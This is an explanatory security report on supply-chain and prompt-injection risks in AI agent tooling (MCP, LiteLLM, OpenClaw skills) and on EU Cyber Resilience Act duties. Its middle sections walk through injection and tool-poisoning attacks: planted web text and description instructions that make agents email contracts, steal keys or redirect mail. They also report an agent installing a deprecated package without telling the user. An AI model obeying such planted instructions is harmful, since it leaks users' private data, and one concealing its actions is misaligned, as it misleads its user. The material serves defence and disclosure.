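Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* explains that a malicious local server can already run any code "by virtue of being run", and that a malicious client already controls the server it started. The SDK does not protect the client and server from each other. The policy also says that STDIO "is not a sandbox" and that anyone who runs a server with reduced permissions must enforce those limits themselves.

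The passage on STDIO relies on the argument Anyscale made about Ray, that an attack matters only if it gives the attacker new power. That argument works when somebody has deliberately connected the two programs. But in OX's web cases, the attacker starts with no control over either program and gains control by choosing the command, so the passage does not address OX's main complaint.

Other makers gave OX similar answers. LangChain said that application developers must check untrusted input, and FastMCP said that starting a program was part of the MCP specification. The makers of the code editor Cursor said that a user had to approve any change to its configuration file. After OX's first report, Anthropic did add advice to its security policy to use STDIO adapters with caution.

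### How LiteLLM fixed its part

LiteLLM's gateway can connect to MCP servers as well as AI models. Users could add a server, or test a connection to one before saving it, and both features passed the user's command to the SDK. LiteLLM describes the resulting vulnerability, CVE-2026-30623, as command injection "via Anthropic's MCP SDK". It responded without waiting for a change to the SDK.

An attacker needed a valid LiteLLM key to exploit the flaw, but companies give these keys to many employees and programs, often just so that they can send questions to a model. Someone with such a key could have run commands on the server that held the company's accounts with every AI provider. The company had never meant to give key holders that power, so the flaw is a vulnerability by Anyscale's own test.

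LiteLLM's patch reserved these features for users with the proxy's administrator role. It first appeared in the test version 1.83.6-nightly, and 1.83.7 was the first stable release to include it. Administrators can still start local servers through the gateway. The patch put the check in LiteLLM, which can identify the user who sent a request and look up what that user may do. The SDK receives only a command from LiteLLM's code, with no information about whether an administrator, an ordinary user or an attacker chose it.

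### Would a safer default have helped?

Flowise, another tool for building AI applications, shows why filtering commands is difficult. Its developers knew about the danger, so they allowed only certain commands and removed special characters from the input. One of the permitted commands was `npx`, which downloads and runs JavaScript packages and which many MCP servers need. OX's researchers got past the filter in a single step by adding the option `-c`, which tells `npx` to run any command that follows.

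OX and flyingpenguin take this as proof that developers can't be expected to protect themselves. But it counts just as strongly against OX's own proposal to put a list of permitted commands in the SDK. A useful list would have to include programs such as `python` and `npx`, which can run almost anything. Anthropic's best technical argument, as VentureBeat describes it, is similarly that filtering would either break STDIO or move the harmful instruction one layer down.

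The manifest and the dangerous mode avoid this problem because neither depends on recognising bad commands. With a manifest, the developer writes the complete command for each server in advance, and the user can only pick one by name. A developer who wants users to enter their own commands would have to switch on the dangerous mode, for which OX suggested the setting `allow_unsafe_command_execution=True`. The setting would not make the commands safer, but no developer could create the risk without typing those words.

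PyTorch took a similar approach when it made restricted loading the default, but the change would cause more problems in MCP. Desktop applications legitimately read commands from a file that the user controls, so many would need the dangerous mode for normal use. Developers might then copy the setting from an example without thinking, and existing programs would stop working until somebody updated them.

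A safer default would not have protected every project on OX's list either. The developers of Flowise and Upsonic had already recognised the danger and tried to limit it. Windsurf had to be able to start the servers in its configuration file, but it did not ask for the programmer's approval. Under MCP's official guidance, as summarised by the security-testing company Penligent, a host should show the exact command, make clear that it will run code on the user's machine, and ask for explicit approval. It should also run the server in a sandbox with limited access to files and the network.

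But most of the products in the table simply passed a user's text to the launcher. When so many separate teams make the same mistake, the interface is probably part of the cause. The name `StdioServerParameters` sounds like a way to describe a connection and gives no hint that whoever fills it in can take over the machine. OX did not report how many projects used the SDK safely, so its findings do not show how common the mistake is, but they are enough to justify a prominent warning in the code. The pyzmq project added a warning in much the same situation.

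The case for a safer default is clearer for Ray than for MCP. Ray's dashboard receives requests directly from users, so it can require a token without taking anything away from authorised users. Criminals had also been exploiting the missing login for years, whereas OX's evidence comes from its own demonstrations. Anthropic has a good reason not to filter commands in the SDK, but a much weaker one for refusing a setting that would have made clear to developers what they were about to allow.

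### Who runs MCP now

MCP no longer formally belonged to Anthropic when OX made its first report. In December 2025 the company had donated it to the new Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, to give the protocol vendor-neutral governance. OX still described Anthropic as MCP's maintainer and addressed its demands to the company. This was understandable, since Anthropic had created the protocol and its SDKs, but any decision to restrict STDIO would now be up to the whole project.

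Anyone who wants to change the protocol submits a Specification Enhancement Proposal for the project's maintainers to consider. Under rules introduced with the July 2026 version, a proposal for the standard cannot become final until the project has a matching test, and the project scores its official SDKs on these tests. A feature must also remain available for at least 12 months after the maintainers mark it for removal. When someone reports a flaw in one SDK, its maintainers check whether the SDKs for other programming languages share it, so they can publish the fixes together. This coordination matters for STDIO because all the official SDKs start local servers in the same way.

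### What the July 2026 version checks

The new specification came out on 28 July 2026. Model Context Protocol's *The 2026-07-28 MCP Specification Release Candidate* (2026) had described its contents in advance. The largest change was to make the protocol stateless. Previously, a client opened a session with a remote server and included the session's ID in every later request. Now each request carries everything the server needs, so any copy of the server can answer, which makes large services easier to run. The change also alters "what the protocol is responsible for", as Jaiswal (2026) wrote for the Agentic AI Foundation in *MCP 2026-07-28*.

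| Task | What the protocol now requires | What developers still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Logging in to a remote server | The client checks which login service sent a reply and uses its credentials only with the service that issued them | Decide what each user may do |
| Keeping track of a task | Each request includes the protocol version and details of the client | Store the task's data and check who may use it |
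| Asking the user a question | The server may ask only while it is handling a request from the client | Make the question clear and act on the answer |
| Routing a request | The server rejects a request if its routing headers and contents disagree | Set rules for which tools a gateway allows |
| Reading a tool's input rules | The software must not automatically fetch definitions from outside addresses | Limit how complex the rules can be and how long checking them takes |
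| Starting a local server | The announcement includes no new limit on commands | Choose the command, ask for approval and restrict the program |

The login rules address mix-up attacks, in which a malicious login service tricks a client into sending it a login code issued by a legitimate one. The danger is greater in MCP because one client often deals with many servers, each of which may use a different login service. Under the new rules, a login service can include its identity in its reply, and the client must check that it matches the expected service. The protection is still incomplete because clients won't be required to reject replies with no identity until a later version.

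Dropping sessions gives developers another check to get right. Suppose a customer uses the retailer's chatbot to fill a shopping basket. The server creates the basket and returns a number for it, and the model includes that number when it adds an item. The release announcement recommends this method because the model can see the number and use it with several tools. But because the number passes through the model, the model can confuse it with another, or an attacker can change it through prompt injection. The server must therefore check that the basket belongs to the logged-in customer. OpenAI added the same kind of check to ChatGPT after the Redis leak.

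A similar problem arises when a server needs the user's confirmation. The server sends the client a question, such as whether to delete three files, and a record of the task's progress. The client returns the record with the user's answer. In the announcement's example, the record is ordinary text in a simple encoding and includes the three file names. Anyone who handles the record in transit could replace those names, so a server that relies on it needs its own way to detect changes.

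These login and session rules apply mainly to remote servers and would not have stopped the attacks that OX demonstrated. The project's Security Interest Group is working on a question closer to that dispute. According to Model Context Protocol, its remit includes ways to verify that a server is what it claims to be before a client sends it requests, for instance through signed statements. If hosts made this check before starting a local program, they could refuse any command that did not match a trusted server, much as they could with OX's manifest. The group only examines such ideas and passes them on, so making the check mandatory would still require a formal proposal and the maintainers' approval.

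## Add-ons for AI agents: malicious, abandoned and badly combined tools

The dispute over MCP was about how an application starts a tool. Connecting a tool creates further risks, because the model reads text that the tool's author wrote and may act on it with the user's permissions. The danger is greatest in agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by calling tools repeatedly without a person directing each step. Since 2025, researchers have found malicious add-ons that stole data, and abandoned ones that coding agents kept installing. They have also shown that add-ons with no flaw of their own can leak data when an agent uses them together.

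### What a connected tool adds to the risk

A malicious library can do anything that the program loading it can do. An agent's add-on can often do more, because the user has already given the agent access to email, files and company accounts. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, warns that nothing separates a skill's instructions from the agent's authority. A malicious skill can therefore act through any account the agent is logged in to.

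An add-on's description can cause harm even if nobody uses the tool, because the host puts the description in the model's input as soon as the connection opens. The author can change the description after installation, when most hosts no longer check it. The host also puts the descriptions of all connected tools into the same input, so text from one add-on can change how the model uses another.

### A leak with three working tools

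Suppose an employee of the retailer has an AI assistant with three add-ons. One reads files in a company folder, one searches the web and returns pages, and one sends email. The employee asks the assistant to compare the prices in a confidential supplier contract with current market prices and email the result to a manager.

The model calls the file tool, and the host adds the contract to the model's input. The model then calls the search tool, which returns several web pages. A stranger has written a sentence on one of them telling AI assistants to email the documents they are working on to a certain address. The host adds that page to the same input. The model receives both the employee's request and the stranger's sentence as text, and it can't reliably separate the instruction it should follow from the one it shouldn't. It may therefore call the email tool and send the stranger the contract.

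Each tool worked as its maker promised, so a code audit would find nothing wrong and there would be no CVE to search for. The software developer Simon Willison calls the mixture of private data, untrusted instructions and a way to send data out a "toxic combination" that MCP tools can easily create. Disconnecting the email tool may not be enough, because a request for a web page can also carry data to the page's owner. It would be safer for the assistant to search the web in one session and read the contract in another.

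Security researchers demonstrated such a leak in May 2025 with a single add-on, GitHub's own MCP server, according to *mcp-security-workshop* (2026), a catalogue of MCP attacks. The attacker posted a comment with hidden instructions on a user's public project. When the user asked the agent to review the project's open comments, it published information from the user's private projects, including salary information, in the public one. The model was Claude 4 Opus, whose safety training did not prevent the leak. One demonstration does not establish a success rate, and later models may resist better. But the attack did not need a bug in GitHub's server, so GitHub had nothing to patch.

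### Tool poisoning

An add-on's author can also put the harmful instructions in the tool's description. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) called this tool poisoning and demonstrated it in April 2025 in the code editor Cursor. The company built an MCP server with a tool that adds two numbers. The tool's description contained instructions for the model to first read two files, one with logins for other MCP servers and one with a private key, then pass their contents to the tool in an extra field without mentioning it.

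When the user asked for a sum, the agent sent both files to the server. Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but its dialogue showed only part of the input, without the key.

In a second test, Invariant connected a trusted email tool alongside the malicious adding tool. The adding tool's description contained an instruction to send all email to a different address, supposedly for technical reasons. The agent then sent every message to the attacker, even when the user had named another recipient. The adding tool never had to run, so a user who checked the call log would have seen only the trusted tool.

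Invariant sells software for guarding agents and reported no success rates, but its proposed remedies are sensible. Hosts could show users a tool's full description, store its hash, and stop if the description changes. Comparing hashes is simple and reliably detects such changes. A proposal to add cryptographic signatures to tool definitions did not make it into the MCP specification in July 2025, so hosts have to arrange such checks themselves.

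A fixed description does not prevent attacks through other text that a server sends. In the same month, the security company CyberArk planted instructions in five kinds of such text, including tool results and error messages. This text normally changes with every call, so there is no approved version to compare it with.

### postmark-mcp

The first malicious MCP server that researchers found in real use worked without manipulating the model. Postmark, a service that companies use to send email, maintains an official MCP server on GitHub. Another developer copied the code and published it on npm as postmark-mcp. According to Koi, a security company, the first 15 versions worked normally. Version 1.0.16, which The Hacker News (2025) dates to 17 September 2025, added one line of code that sent the developer a blind copy of every email.

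The developer appeared to use a real name and had a long record of legitimate projects, so checking the author's reputation would not have helped. When Koi asked for an explanation, the developer deleted the package from npm without replying. Installed copies kept forwarding email until users removed them.

Koi estimated that the package was sending out 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day from about 300 organisations. Koi started with 1,500 downloads a week, assumed that a fifth were in active use, each at a separate organisation, and guessed that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* gives a total of just over 1,643 downloads, only slightly more than Koi's weekly figure. The real number of victims is unknown and may be much smaller than 300.

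Koi reports that the change in this case was in the code, so a host comparing tool descriptions would probably have missed it, although the mcp-security-workshop catalogue lists the case as an example of a description that changed after approval. A signature would not have helped either, because the developer was the package's real publisher. A three-day cooldown would have avoided the malicious LiteLLM releases of March and October 2026, but it would probably have been too short here, because OSV's public record of the malicious package, *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), appeared nine days after the release.

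### OpenClaw's skill store

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers, where it can execute commands, change files and use the network. VirusTotal (2026), a malware-scanning service, points out that an attack on OpenClaw can affect almost the whole system unless the user confines the agent. Users extend OpenClaw with skills, packages built around a file of written instructions, sometimes with scripts. Most skills come from ClawHub, the project's public store.

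Koi (2026) audited all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, 335 of them apparently from one campaign. They posed as tools for cryptocurrency trading, YouTube summaries or office work. Their instructions listed another program as a requirement, and that program stole passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets, so the skill itself could contain little more than the request to install it.

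*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that anyone with an instruction file and an account more than a week old could publish a skill without proving their identity.

Counts of the malicious skills vary widely. By 16 February 2026 Koi had found 824 in a store that had grown to more than 10,700 skills. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* cites another security team's count of at least 1,184 by 5 February, from only twelve accounts. *Technical Report* (2026) confirmed 76, counting renamed copies as separate skills, but its researchers did not have time to check everything their scanner had flagged. The methods differ too much for these counts to show whether the problem was growing or shrinking.

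OpenClaw responded in February by having VirusTotal scan every skill. It said a language model would examine each skill's instructions and scripts together. The store would automatically approve skills rated benign, add a warning to suspicious ones and block downloads of malicious ones. It would also rescan all active skills daily. OpenClaw acknowledged that this would not catch everything, and that a skill could direct an agent to do harm in plain language without containing any known malware.

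### How well scanners find malicious skills

Two large studies of ClawHub tested this kind of scanning. In *From Instructions to Exploits*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a skill for editing presentations that shows why such scanning is hard. Its instructions told the agent to run a backup script after each edit, which sounds routine. The script uploaded the file to a fixed address, as many honest scripts do. A reviewer would have to read the instructions and the script together to see that the skill sent the user's presentations to a stranger. Two scanners using fixed rules classified the skill as benign.

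Zhao and colleagues built a scanner that uses a language model to translate a skill's written instructions into simple program steps. The scanner then links these steps to the skill's code and applies fixed rules to trace where private data could go. They tested it with five language models on 117 malicious and 117 benign skills. On average, it caught 95 percent of the malicious skills, and 80 percent of the skills it flagged were malicious.

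They then scanned 66,157 skills that were public on ClawHub on 20 April 2026. The scanner flagged 2,473. After running these in an isolated environment and reviewing them by hand, the researchers confirmed 627 as malicious, about a quarter of those flagged. Malicious skills were a tiny part of the store, compared with half of the test set, so even a low false-alarm rate produced more false alarms than real finds. The true total could be higher than 627 because nobody reviewed the 63,684 skills that the scanner passed.

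OpenClaw had started its own scanning about ten weeks earlier, so it had apparently missed these 627 skills or left them available. Two accounts had published 88 percent of them, 354 from one and 198 from the other. A limit on how many skills a new account may publish would have slowed both down without requiring OpenClaw to judge the skills themselves. By 15 July the store had removed everything from these two accounts, and only 23 of the 627 skills remained in its records.

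*After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) examined the three scanners whose results accompany ClawHub's listings. By June 2026, all three had rated 61,990 skills. At least one scanner flagged 24,148 of these, but all three flagged only 446. To find out which scanner was right, two experienced annotators judged 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. Xiong and Zhang weighted these judgments to represent a pool of 276 skills whose exact files they could verify.

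| Scanner | Share of concerning skills it flagged | Share of its flags that were correct |
|---|---:|---:|
| Language model | 61% | 67% |
| VirusTotal | 25% | 51% |
| Static analysis (fixed rules applied to the files) | 22% | 75% |

The annotators also found a concern in 24 percent of the skills that no scanner had flagged. These error rates apply to the pool, not to the whole store. The annotators looked for anything that deserved human review, such as a privacy problem, so the table doesn't mean that VirusTotal misses three quarters of all malware. Still, the table shows that a clean result is weak evidence that a skill is safe.

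Warnings are not very informative either. *Context Matters* (2026) reports that scanners flagged 46.8 percent of ClawHub's skills as suspicious, compared with 23 and 6 percent in two other stores. Zhao and colleagues confirmed under 1 percent of skills as malicious, so most of ClawHub's warnings are probably false alarms, and users are likely to ignore warnings that appear on nearly half the skills. Other users offer little guidance. Xiong and Zhang found that 78 percent of skills had no stars or comments.

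### Servers that nobody will patch

An add-on can also become dangerous when its maintainers stop working on it. Zorz (2026), in *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched*, reports on research by the security company Glow. Glow's researchers read transcripts of developers asking coding agents to set up an MCP server, and called the pattern they found MCPhantom. In one case, the developer wanted a server for GitHub. GitHub maintains one, but the agent chose an old example server from Anthropic that, according to its repository, will receive no more security updates.

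Glow looked only at sessions in which an agent installed or suggested a deprecated server. In 98 percent of them, the agent appears to have taken the old name from the model's training data, and in the rest the user had asked for that package. Because of how the sessions were selected, the figure does not measure how often agents make this mistake. The mistake occurred with several agents and with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

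Glow found four serious flaws in the old servers. The worst was in a server that lets an agent control a web browser. An attacker could use prompt injection to make the server start any other program instead. The developer had approved web browsing, and the host applied that approval to the new program too. Glow had seen no attacks that used the flaw.

When Glow reported the flaw, the maintainers replied that they had archived the server in May 2025 and would not fix it. They offered to consider marking the package as deprecated on npm, but `npx`, the tool that usually starts such servers, installs deprecated packages anyway. In one session, an agent looked up the package, received a deprecation notice, installed it anyway and did not tell the user.

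The deprecated packages have had more than 17.3 million downloads since July 2025, though this is not a count of users. An SBOM would rarely reveal the problem, because the agent installs these servers on a developer's machine without adding them to any dependency file, and the four flaws have no CVEs. Old servers may also lack newer protections, since MCP has changed its login rules four times (Dhamsania, 2026, *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*).

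The maintainers gave fair notice to anyone who reads the repository. That was reasonable when people chose the packages themselves, but it is a poor way to warn users whose agents choose for them. Glow's Nadav Claude Cohen thinks only a fix from the packages' owners would protect people who keep using these servers. Retraining models to forget the old names would be expensive. Coding agents could be built to refuse deprecated packages, but every maker would have to do this.

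### The same flaw in five unrelated servers

Maintained servers from large organisations have had serious flaws too. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, reported that five organisations had fixed the same type of mistake: Google, JPMorgan, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate (DINUM) and the Indonesian city of Tangerang. The independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin had reported all five flaws.

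An MCP server that fetches web addresses for a model and returns the contents can be vulnerable to server-side request forgery. If the server runs inside a company's network, it can reach internal systems that outsiders can't. An attacker who influences the model, for instance through a web page, can then have the server fetch an internal address. Bishop Fox's *Otto Support* describes this as an old web vulnerability in a new setting and warns that it can give attackers a foothold in a company's cloud account.

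Google's server for connecting agents to databases did not check where an address led or whether it redirected to another one. The CVE for this flaw has a severity score of 8.0 out of 10. Google's fix lets operators allow or block ranges of addresses. JPMorgan's server had two tools that fetched documents, and only one checked the address. JPMorgan had adapted the server from an Amazon project that never fetched addresses supplied by the caller, so JPMorgan's changes introduced the mistake.

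In ShadowMQ, the unsafe code had spread partly by copying. Mohiuddin predicted in May 2026 that teams with no shared code would make the request-forgery mistake independently, and the five fixes support this. The fixes don't show how common the mistake is, because he chose which servers to examine. CloudSEK cites a much larger scan by BlueRock, another security company, which found 36.7 percent of more than 7,000 MCP servers vulnerable. That figure is second-hand and comes from a security company, and a scanner's finding does not prove that an attacker could reach anything valuable.

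Mohiuddin said that five US federal servers still had unresolved findings in October, including one for veterans' benefit claims. The fix is well known and entirely within the control of whoever writes the server.

### What each party could have done

| Case | Add-on's author | Store or registry | Host's maker | User or deployer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three working tools | Offer read-only versions and narrow logins | Label tools that read outside text or send data | Restrict sending once private data and outside text are in the same session | Keep web search and confidential files apart |
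| Tool poisoning | The author is the attacker | Scan descriptions for instructions about other tools or files | Show full descriptions and inputs; ask again after a change | Avoid unknown servers, especially alongside sensitive tools |
| postmark-mcp | The author was the attacker; Postmark could have registered the name on npm first | Examine updates to packages that handle email | Little, because the server added the extra recipient after the call | Use Postmark's own code; check mail logs for unknown recipients |
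| ClawHub skills | The authors were the attackers | Verify publishers, limit uploads, review before listing | Confine skills by default | Refuse extra programs that a skill asks for |
| MCPhantom | Fix the flaws or release a final version that warns users | Mark packages as deprecated | Refuse deprecated packages or ask the user first | Name the exact server to install |
| Request forgery | Check every address before fetching it | Test for the flaw before listing | Little, because the request leaves from the server | Block the server from internal systems it does not need |

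The host's maker is best placed to prevent harm from a combination of tools, because the host is the only software that handles all of their descriptions and data. An email tool's author, for example, can't know whether the user will also connect a search tool. For malicious skills, the store can protect all users at once, but OpenClaw chose to open its store, ClawHub, with almost no entry requirements. Users could have avoided some of these attacks, but often only by reading code or descriptions that their software did not show them.

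A store that also runs the add-ons can itself become a target. Smithery, a service that hosts MCP servers, had a flaw that exposed a login token with broad control over more than 3,000 of them, according to SC Media's *MCP servers emerge as new supply chain risk as real attacks accelerate*. Even users of a server without flaws of its own would still have depended on Smithery's security.

### Fixed versions, approval and narrow permissions

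Pinning an add-on to one version protects users only if the packages it depends on are pinned too. *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (Zorz, 2026) describes a test by the network-security company Corelight, in which one of the company's MCP servers was pinned to a single release but ran with 15 different sets of dependencies in five weeks. The program that started the server ignored the project's lockfile and fetched the dependencies from PyPI whenever it rebuilt the server's environment. Of the server's 69 packages, 23 changed, including the one that handled encryption.

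Corelight then reviewed 35 servers from two vendors' catalogues and its own lab. For 23 of them, the recommended installation could fetch new dependencies at launch, installation or rebuild. The sample was small, but the official instructions were at fault, so even users who followed them were exposed.

Corelight tested complete freezing by installing five servers from lockfiles with hashes, switching off update checks and starting the servers 457 times over two weeks. The packages never changed. But when Corelight froze one of the servers, 40 of its packages were already older than the versions the usual launcher would have fetched, and some of those packages mattered for security. Someone therefore has to review updates regularly. Remote servers cannot be frozen this way.

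Demonstrations have shown several ways around user approval. Cursor's dialogue hid the stolen key, and permission to browse with the browser server also allowed programs to run. Showing the whole description does not always help. The security company Trail of Bits hid instructions from users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by making the text the same colour as its background. Palo Alto Networks showed that a malicious server can also send approval requests until the user gives up and clicks "Always Allow". None of these demonstrations measured how many people would approve a harmful call. Approval is probably most useful for rare and serious actions, such as deleting files or sending a document outside the company, and only if the dialogue shows exactly what will happen.

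Narrow permissions limit what an attacker can take even if nobody spots the attack. In the GitHub demonstration, the agent's token covered all of the user's projects. If it had covered only the public project, the attacker could not have taken anything private, whatever the model did. This argument rests on how access works rather than on measured results, but it holds even for attacks that nobody has thought of yet. However, an add-on needs some access to be useful. postmark-mcp had to handle email to do its job, and that access was enough to let it steal email.

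Isolation has a similar limit. A sandbox can keep a skill away from passwords and files elsewhere on the computer, which would have limited the damage from much of the ClawHub malware if the user had also run the extra program inside it. A sandbox would probably not have stopped postmark-mcp, because it added a recipient to otherwise normal emails. MCP has no built-in barrier between servers connected to the same agent, so for now the user or the host's maker has to separate them, for example by giving an untrusted server its own session with no access to private data.

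## European law: duties of product makers, open-source stewards and volunteers

Until recently, EU law set no general security requirements for software products. The companies in the earlier cases could largely decide which components to check, how fast to repair them and whom to warn. Three laws are now limiting that freedom. The Cyber Resilience Act sets security duties for products, the Product Liability Directive determines who compensates people harmed by a defective product, and the AI Act adds rules for AI systems in sensitive uses such as hiring. All three put the main burden on the company that sells the finished product and spare most people who give their code away.

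### When free software counts as commercial

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), Regulation 2024/2847, covers software and hardware that connects to a device or network. It places its heaviest duties on the manufacturer, defined in Article 3(13) as anyone who develops a product, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name, even free of charge. The Act applies only if the manufacturer supplies the product "in the course of a commercial activity" (Article 3(22)).

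Charging a price is the clearest sign of commercial activity. Recital 15, in the explanatory introduction that helps courts interpret the Act, lists others. A developer may be acting commercially by selling technical support for more than it costs to provide, using free software to sell other services, or requiring users to hand over personal data for purposes unrelated to the software's security or compatibility. Accepting donations that exceed the project's costs can also count, unless the developer doesn't intend to make a profit. Developers who unexpectedly receive more in donations than they spend may therefore have to explain their intentions.

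The test is narrower for an open-source component that other companies build into their products. According to recital 18, such a component is on the market only if its original maker earns money from it. Using a volunteer's library in paid products does not make the volunteer a manufacturer, even if some of the companies that use it help pay for its development. People who only contribute code to somebody else's project also have no duties under the Act.

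A company that gives away one edition and sells another is harder to classify. The free versions of LiteLLM and Ray attract customers to their makers' paid products, so a regulator would probably treat both companies as manufacturers.

The Act requires little of registries, even though they could protect many users at once. Under recital 20, a site that only hosts packages is not supplying them commercially, so hosting alone does not oblige PyPI to inspect uploads. The same reasoning probably covers ClawHub, the OpenClaw skill store where researchers found hundreds of malicious add-ons.

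### Checking and repairing other people's code

Article 13(5) of the Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to exercise due diligence when they build in other people's components, including non-commercial open-source ones. Recital 34 suggests four checks:

- whether the component has a CE marking, by which a manufacturer declares that a product meets EU rules
- whether it receives regular security updates
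- whether public databases list vulnerabilities in it
- whether it passes additional security tests

A manufacturer should carry out one or more of these checks, depending on the risk. Software can do the first three automatically, which matters when an AI system has thousands of dependencies. But those three would not have found the redis-py bug before ChatGPT's data leak, because the bug had no CVE yet. They would not have exposed LiteLLM's malicious versions either, because the project published updates often. Only testing or a close look at the new release might have helped.

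The duties after a product's release are stricter. Article 13(8) requires the manufacturer to handle vulnerabilities in the whole product, including its components, throughout a support period of at least five years, or less if the product's expected life is shorter. Under Article 13(6), a manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component must report the flaw to the maintainer and repair it in its own product. If the manufacturer has written a fix, it must share the fix with the maintainer. OpenAI did this voluntarily when it sent its patch to the Redis maintainers.

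A manufacturer therefore can't rely on a component's maintainers to fix every flaw. The vLLM project, for example, decided not to repair the unsafe message handling in its old engine. A company whose product still exposed users to that flaw would have to replace the engine, switch it off or write its own fix.

The maintainers have no obligations to the manufacturer in return and do not even have to reply. If they ignore a patch, the manufacturer has to maintain its own modified version of the component and reapply the patch after every update. This is expensive, so the Act gives manufacturers a good reason to choose projects whose maintainers respond, and perhaps to help those maintainers.

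Annex I also requires manufacturers to draw up an SBOM, but it need only cover the product's top-level dependencies. A manufacturer could comply without listing transitive dependencies, and LiteLLM was a transitive dependency when it reached the engineer's computer that crashed in March 2026. Article 13(25) lets authorities request SBOMs to study how far the EU depends on particular open-source components, but a study based on top-level lists would miss many of those components.

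The Act also weakens the defence that dangerous behaviour is "by design". Article 3(40) defines a vulnerability as a weakness or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit, whether or not the maker intended it. Annex I generally requires secure default settings. Anyscale could still argue that Ray is secure when users isolate it as instructed. However, Article 6 requires a product to be secure both in its intended use and under conditions its maker can reasonably foresee, and by 2025 those conditions almost certainly included an open Ray dashboard.

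Breaches of these duties can lead to fines under Article 64 of up to €15 million or 2.5 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Most of the Act applies from 11 December 2027. Products on the market by then need to meet the product requirements only if somebody substantially modifies them afterwards.

### What the open-source foundations won

The European Commission proposed the Act on 15 September 2022. Several free-software organisations objected that it would have a "chilling effect" on open-source development, according to the Wikipedia article *Cyber Resilience Act*. The proposal exempted non-commercial software, but it counted paid technical support as a sign of commercial activity even if the money only covered costs. It also had no separate category for foundations, so a foundation could have had a manufacturer's duties for software that it gave away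 and that thousands of businesses might use.

The final text of the Act meets much of this objection. Recital 15 now allows developers to recover the cost of technical support. Under Recital 18, a non-profit's development work is not commercial if the organisation uses all earnings after costs for its non-profit goals. Lawmakers also created the role of open-source software steward for foundations.

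Article 3(14) defines a steward as a legal person, other than a manufacturer, that gives lasting support to particular open-source products intended for commercial use and keeps them viable. A volunteer working alone can't be a steward, because a steward must be an organisation. A company can be a steward if it supports software it doesn't earn money from.

Under Article 24, a steward must write and follow a security policy that covers how developers handle vulnerabilities and encourages them to share what they find. It must show this policy to the authorities on request and cooperate with them to reduce risks. If a steward helps develop the software, it must report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. A steward must also report severe incidents that affect systems it provides for development, such as a build server.

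Under Article 64(10), stewards can't be fined for any breach of the Act, and under recital 120, member states should not impose other financial penalties on them. This protects foundations with little money, but it leaves authorities with few ways to deal with a steward that ignores its duties.

The Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts MCP, would probably qualify as a steward. It would then need a process for handling reports such as OX Security's, but Article 24 would not require it to change how MCP starts local programs. Manufacturers that build MCP into their products would have to make that feature safe for their users.

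Stewards are not allowed to put the CE marking on the software they support, so manufacturers have to check that software in other ways. Article 25 allows the Commission to set up voluntary security attestations for open-source software, which developers, users or manufacturers could start and pay for. One assessment could then serve every company that uses the component, which would be far more efficient than having each company check it separately. However, the assessment would quickly go out of date for a project with frequent releases.

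### Reporting since September 2026

The reporting duties in Article 14 began on 11 September 2026, 15 months before most of the Act applies. They also cover products that were already on the market. A manufacturer must report two kinds of event to its national computer security incident response team (CSIRT) and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, through a single online platform.

| Step | Vulnerability that attackers are exploiting | Severe security incident |
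|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of learning of it | Within 24 hours of learning of it |
| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours of learning of it | Within 72 hours of learning of it |
| Final report | Within 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available | Within one month of the fuller notification |

A vulnerability must be reported only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it. The ShadowMQ flaws would not have qualified, because researchers found them and nobody had seen an attack. An incident is severe if, for instance, it could introduce malicious code into a product. The first compromise of LiteLLM, in March 2026, happened before the reporting duties began. The second, on 21 October 2026, fits that description and happened 40 days after they began. Any manufacturer that had shipped the malicious version in its product would have had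 to report the incident too.

Under Article 14, the manufacturer sends the notification to the authorities and separately informs affected users, although *CRA Reporting* (Brombach, 2026) describes it as a public report. In exceptional circumstances, a CSIRT can delay sharing the notification with other countries, for example during coordinated disclosure, when researchers and maintainers keep a flaw private until a fix is ready. This matters for open source because a public fix can show attackers where the flaw is.

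Manufacturers had little time to practise on the platform. Brombach noted that it was still unavailable on 3 September, eight days before the duties began. The European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026) announced the start on 11 September, and Markovic's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026) reported three days later that the platform was live. There is little public evidence yet of how well it works. The Commission has until 11 September 2028 to publish its first assessment.

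Enforcement also depends on national law, because each member state sets its own rules on penalties. The Bundestag's interior committee approved Germany's bill for these rules only on 14 October 2026, according to the parliament's *Ausschuss billigt Gesetzentwurf zu Cyberresilienz-Verordnung* (2026). German manufacturers already had to report by then, since an EU regulation applies without a national law. Micro and small enterprises must still report, but they face no fine for missing the 24-hour deadline.

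The starting date for stewards is less clear. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) says that manufacturers' reporting duty began on 11 September 2026 and that stewards must report too, but it gives no separate date for stewards. Article 71 brings forward only the reporting duties in Article 14, which is addressed to manufacturers. Stewards have to report because of Article 24, which applies from 11 December 2027. The later date therefore seems the better reading, although a foundation would be wise to prepare earlier.

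### AI that people use only online

The Cyber Resilience Act regulates products, which generally do not include AI services that people use only through a website. ChatGPT was such a service when it leaked data in March 2023, so the Act's present rules would probably not have covered the leak even if they had been in force.

The Act applies if a company offers its AI assistant as a phone app that sends every question to the company's servers. The app is a product, and because it can't work without the servers, Article 3 counts the server software as part of the product, under the name "remote data processing". The company must secure the components in both the app and the server software. If it ran the same servers without offering an app, the Act would not apply to it.

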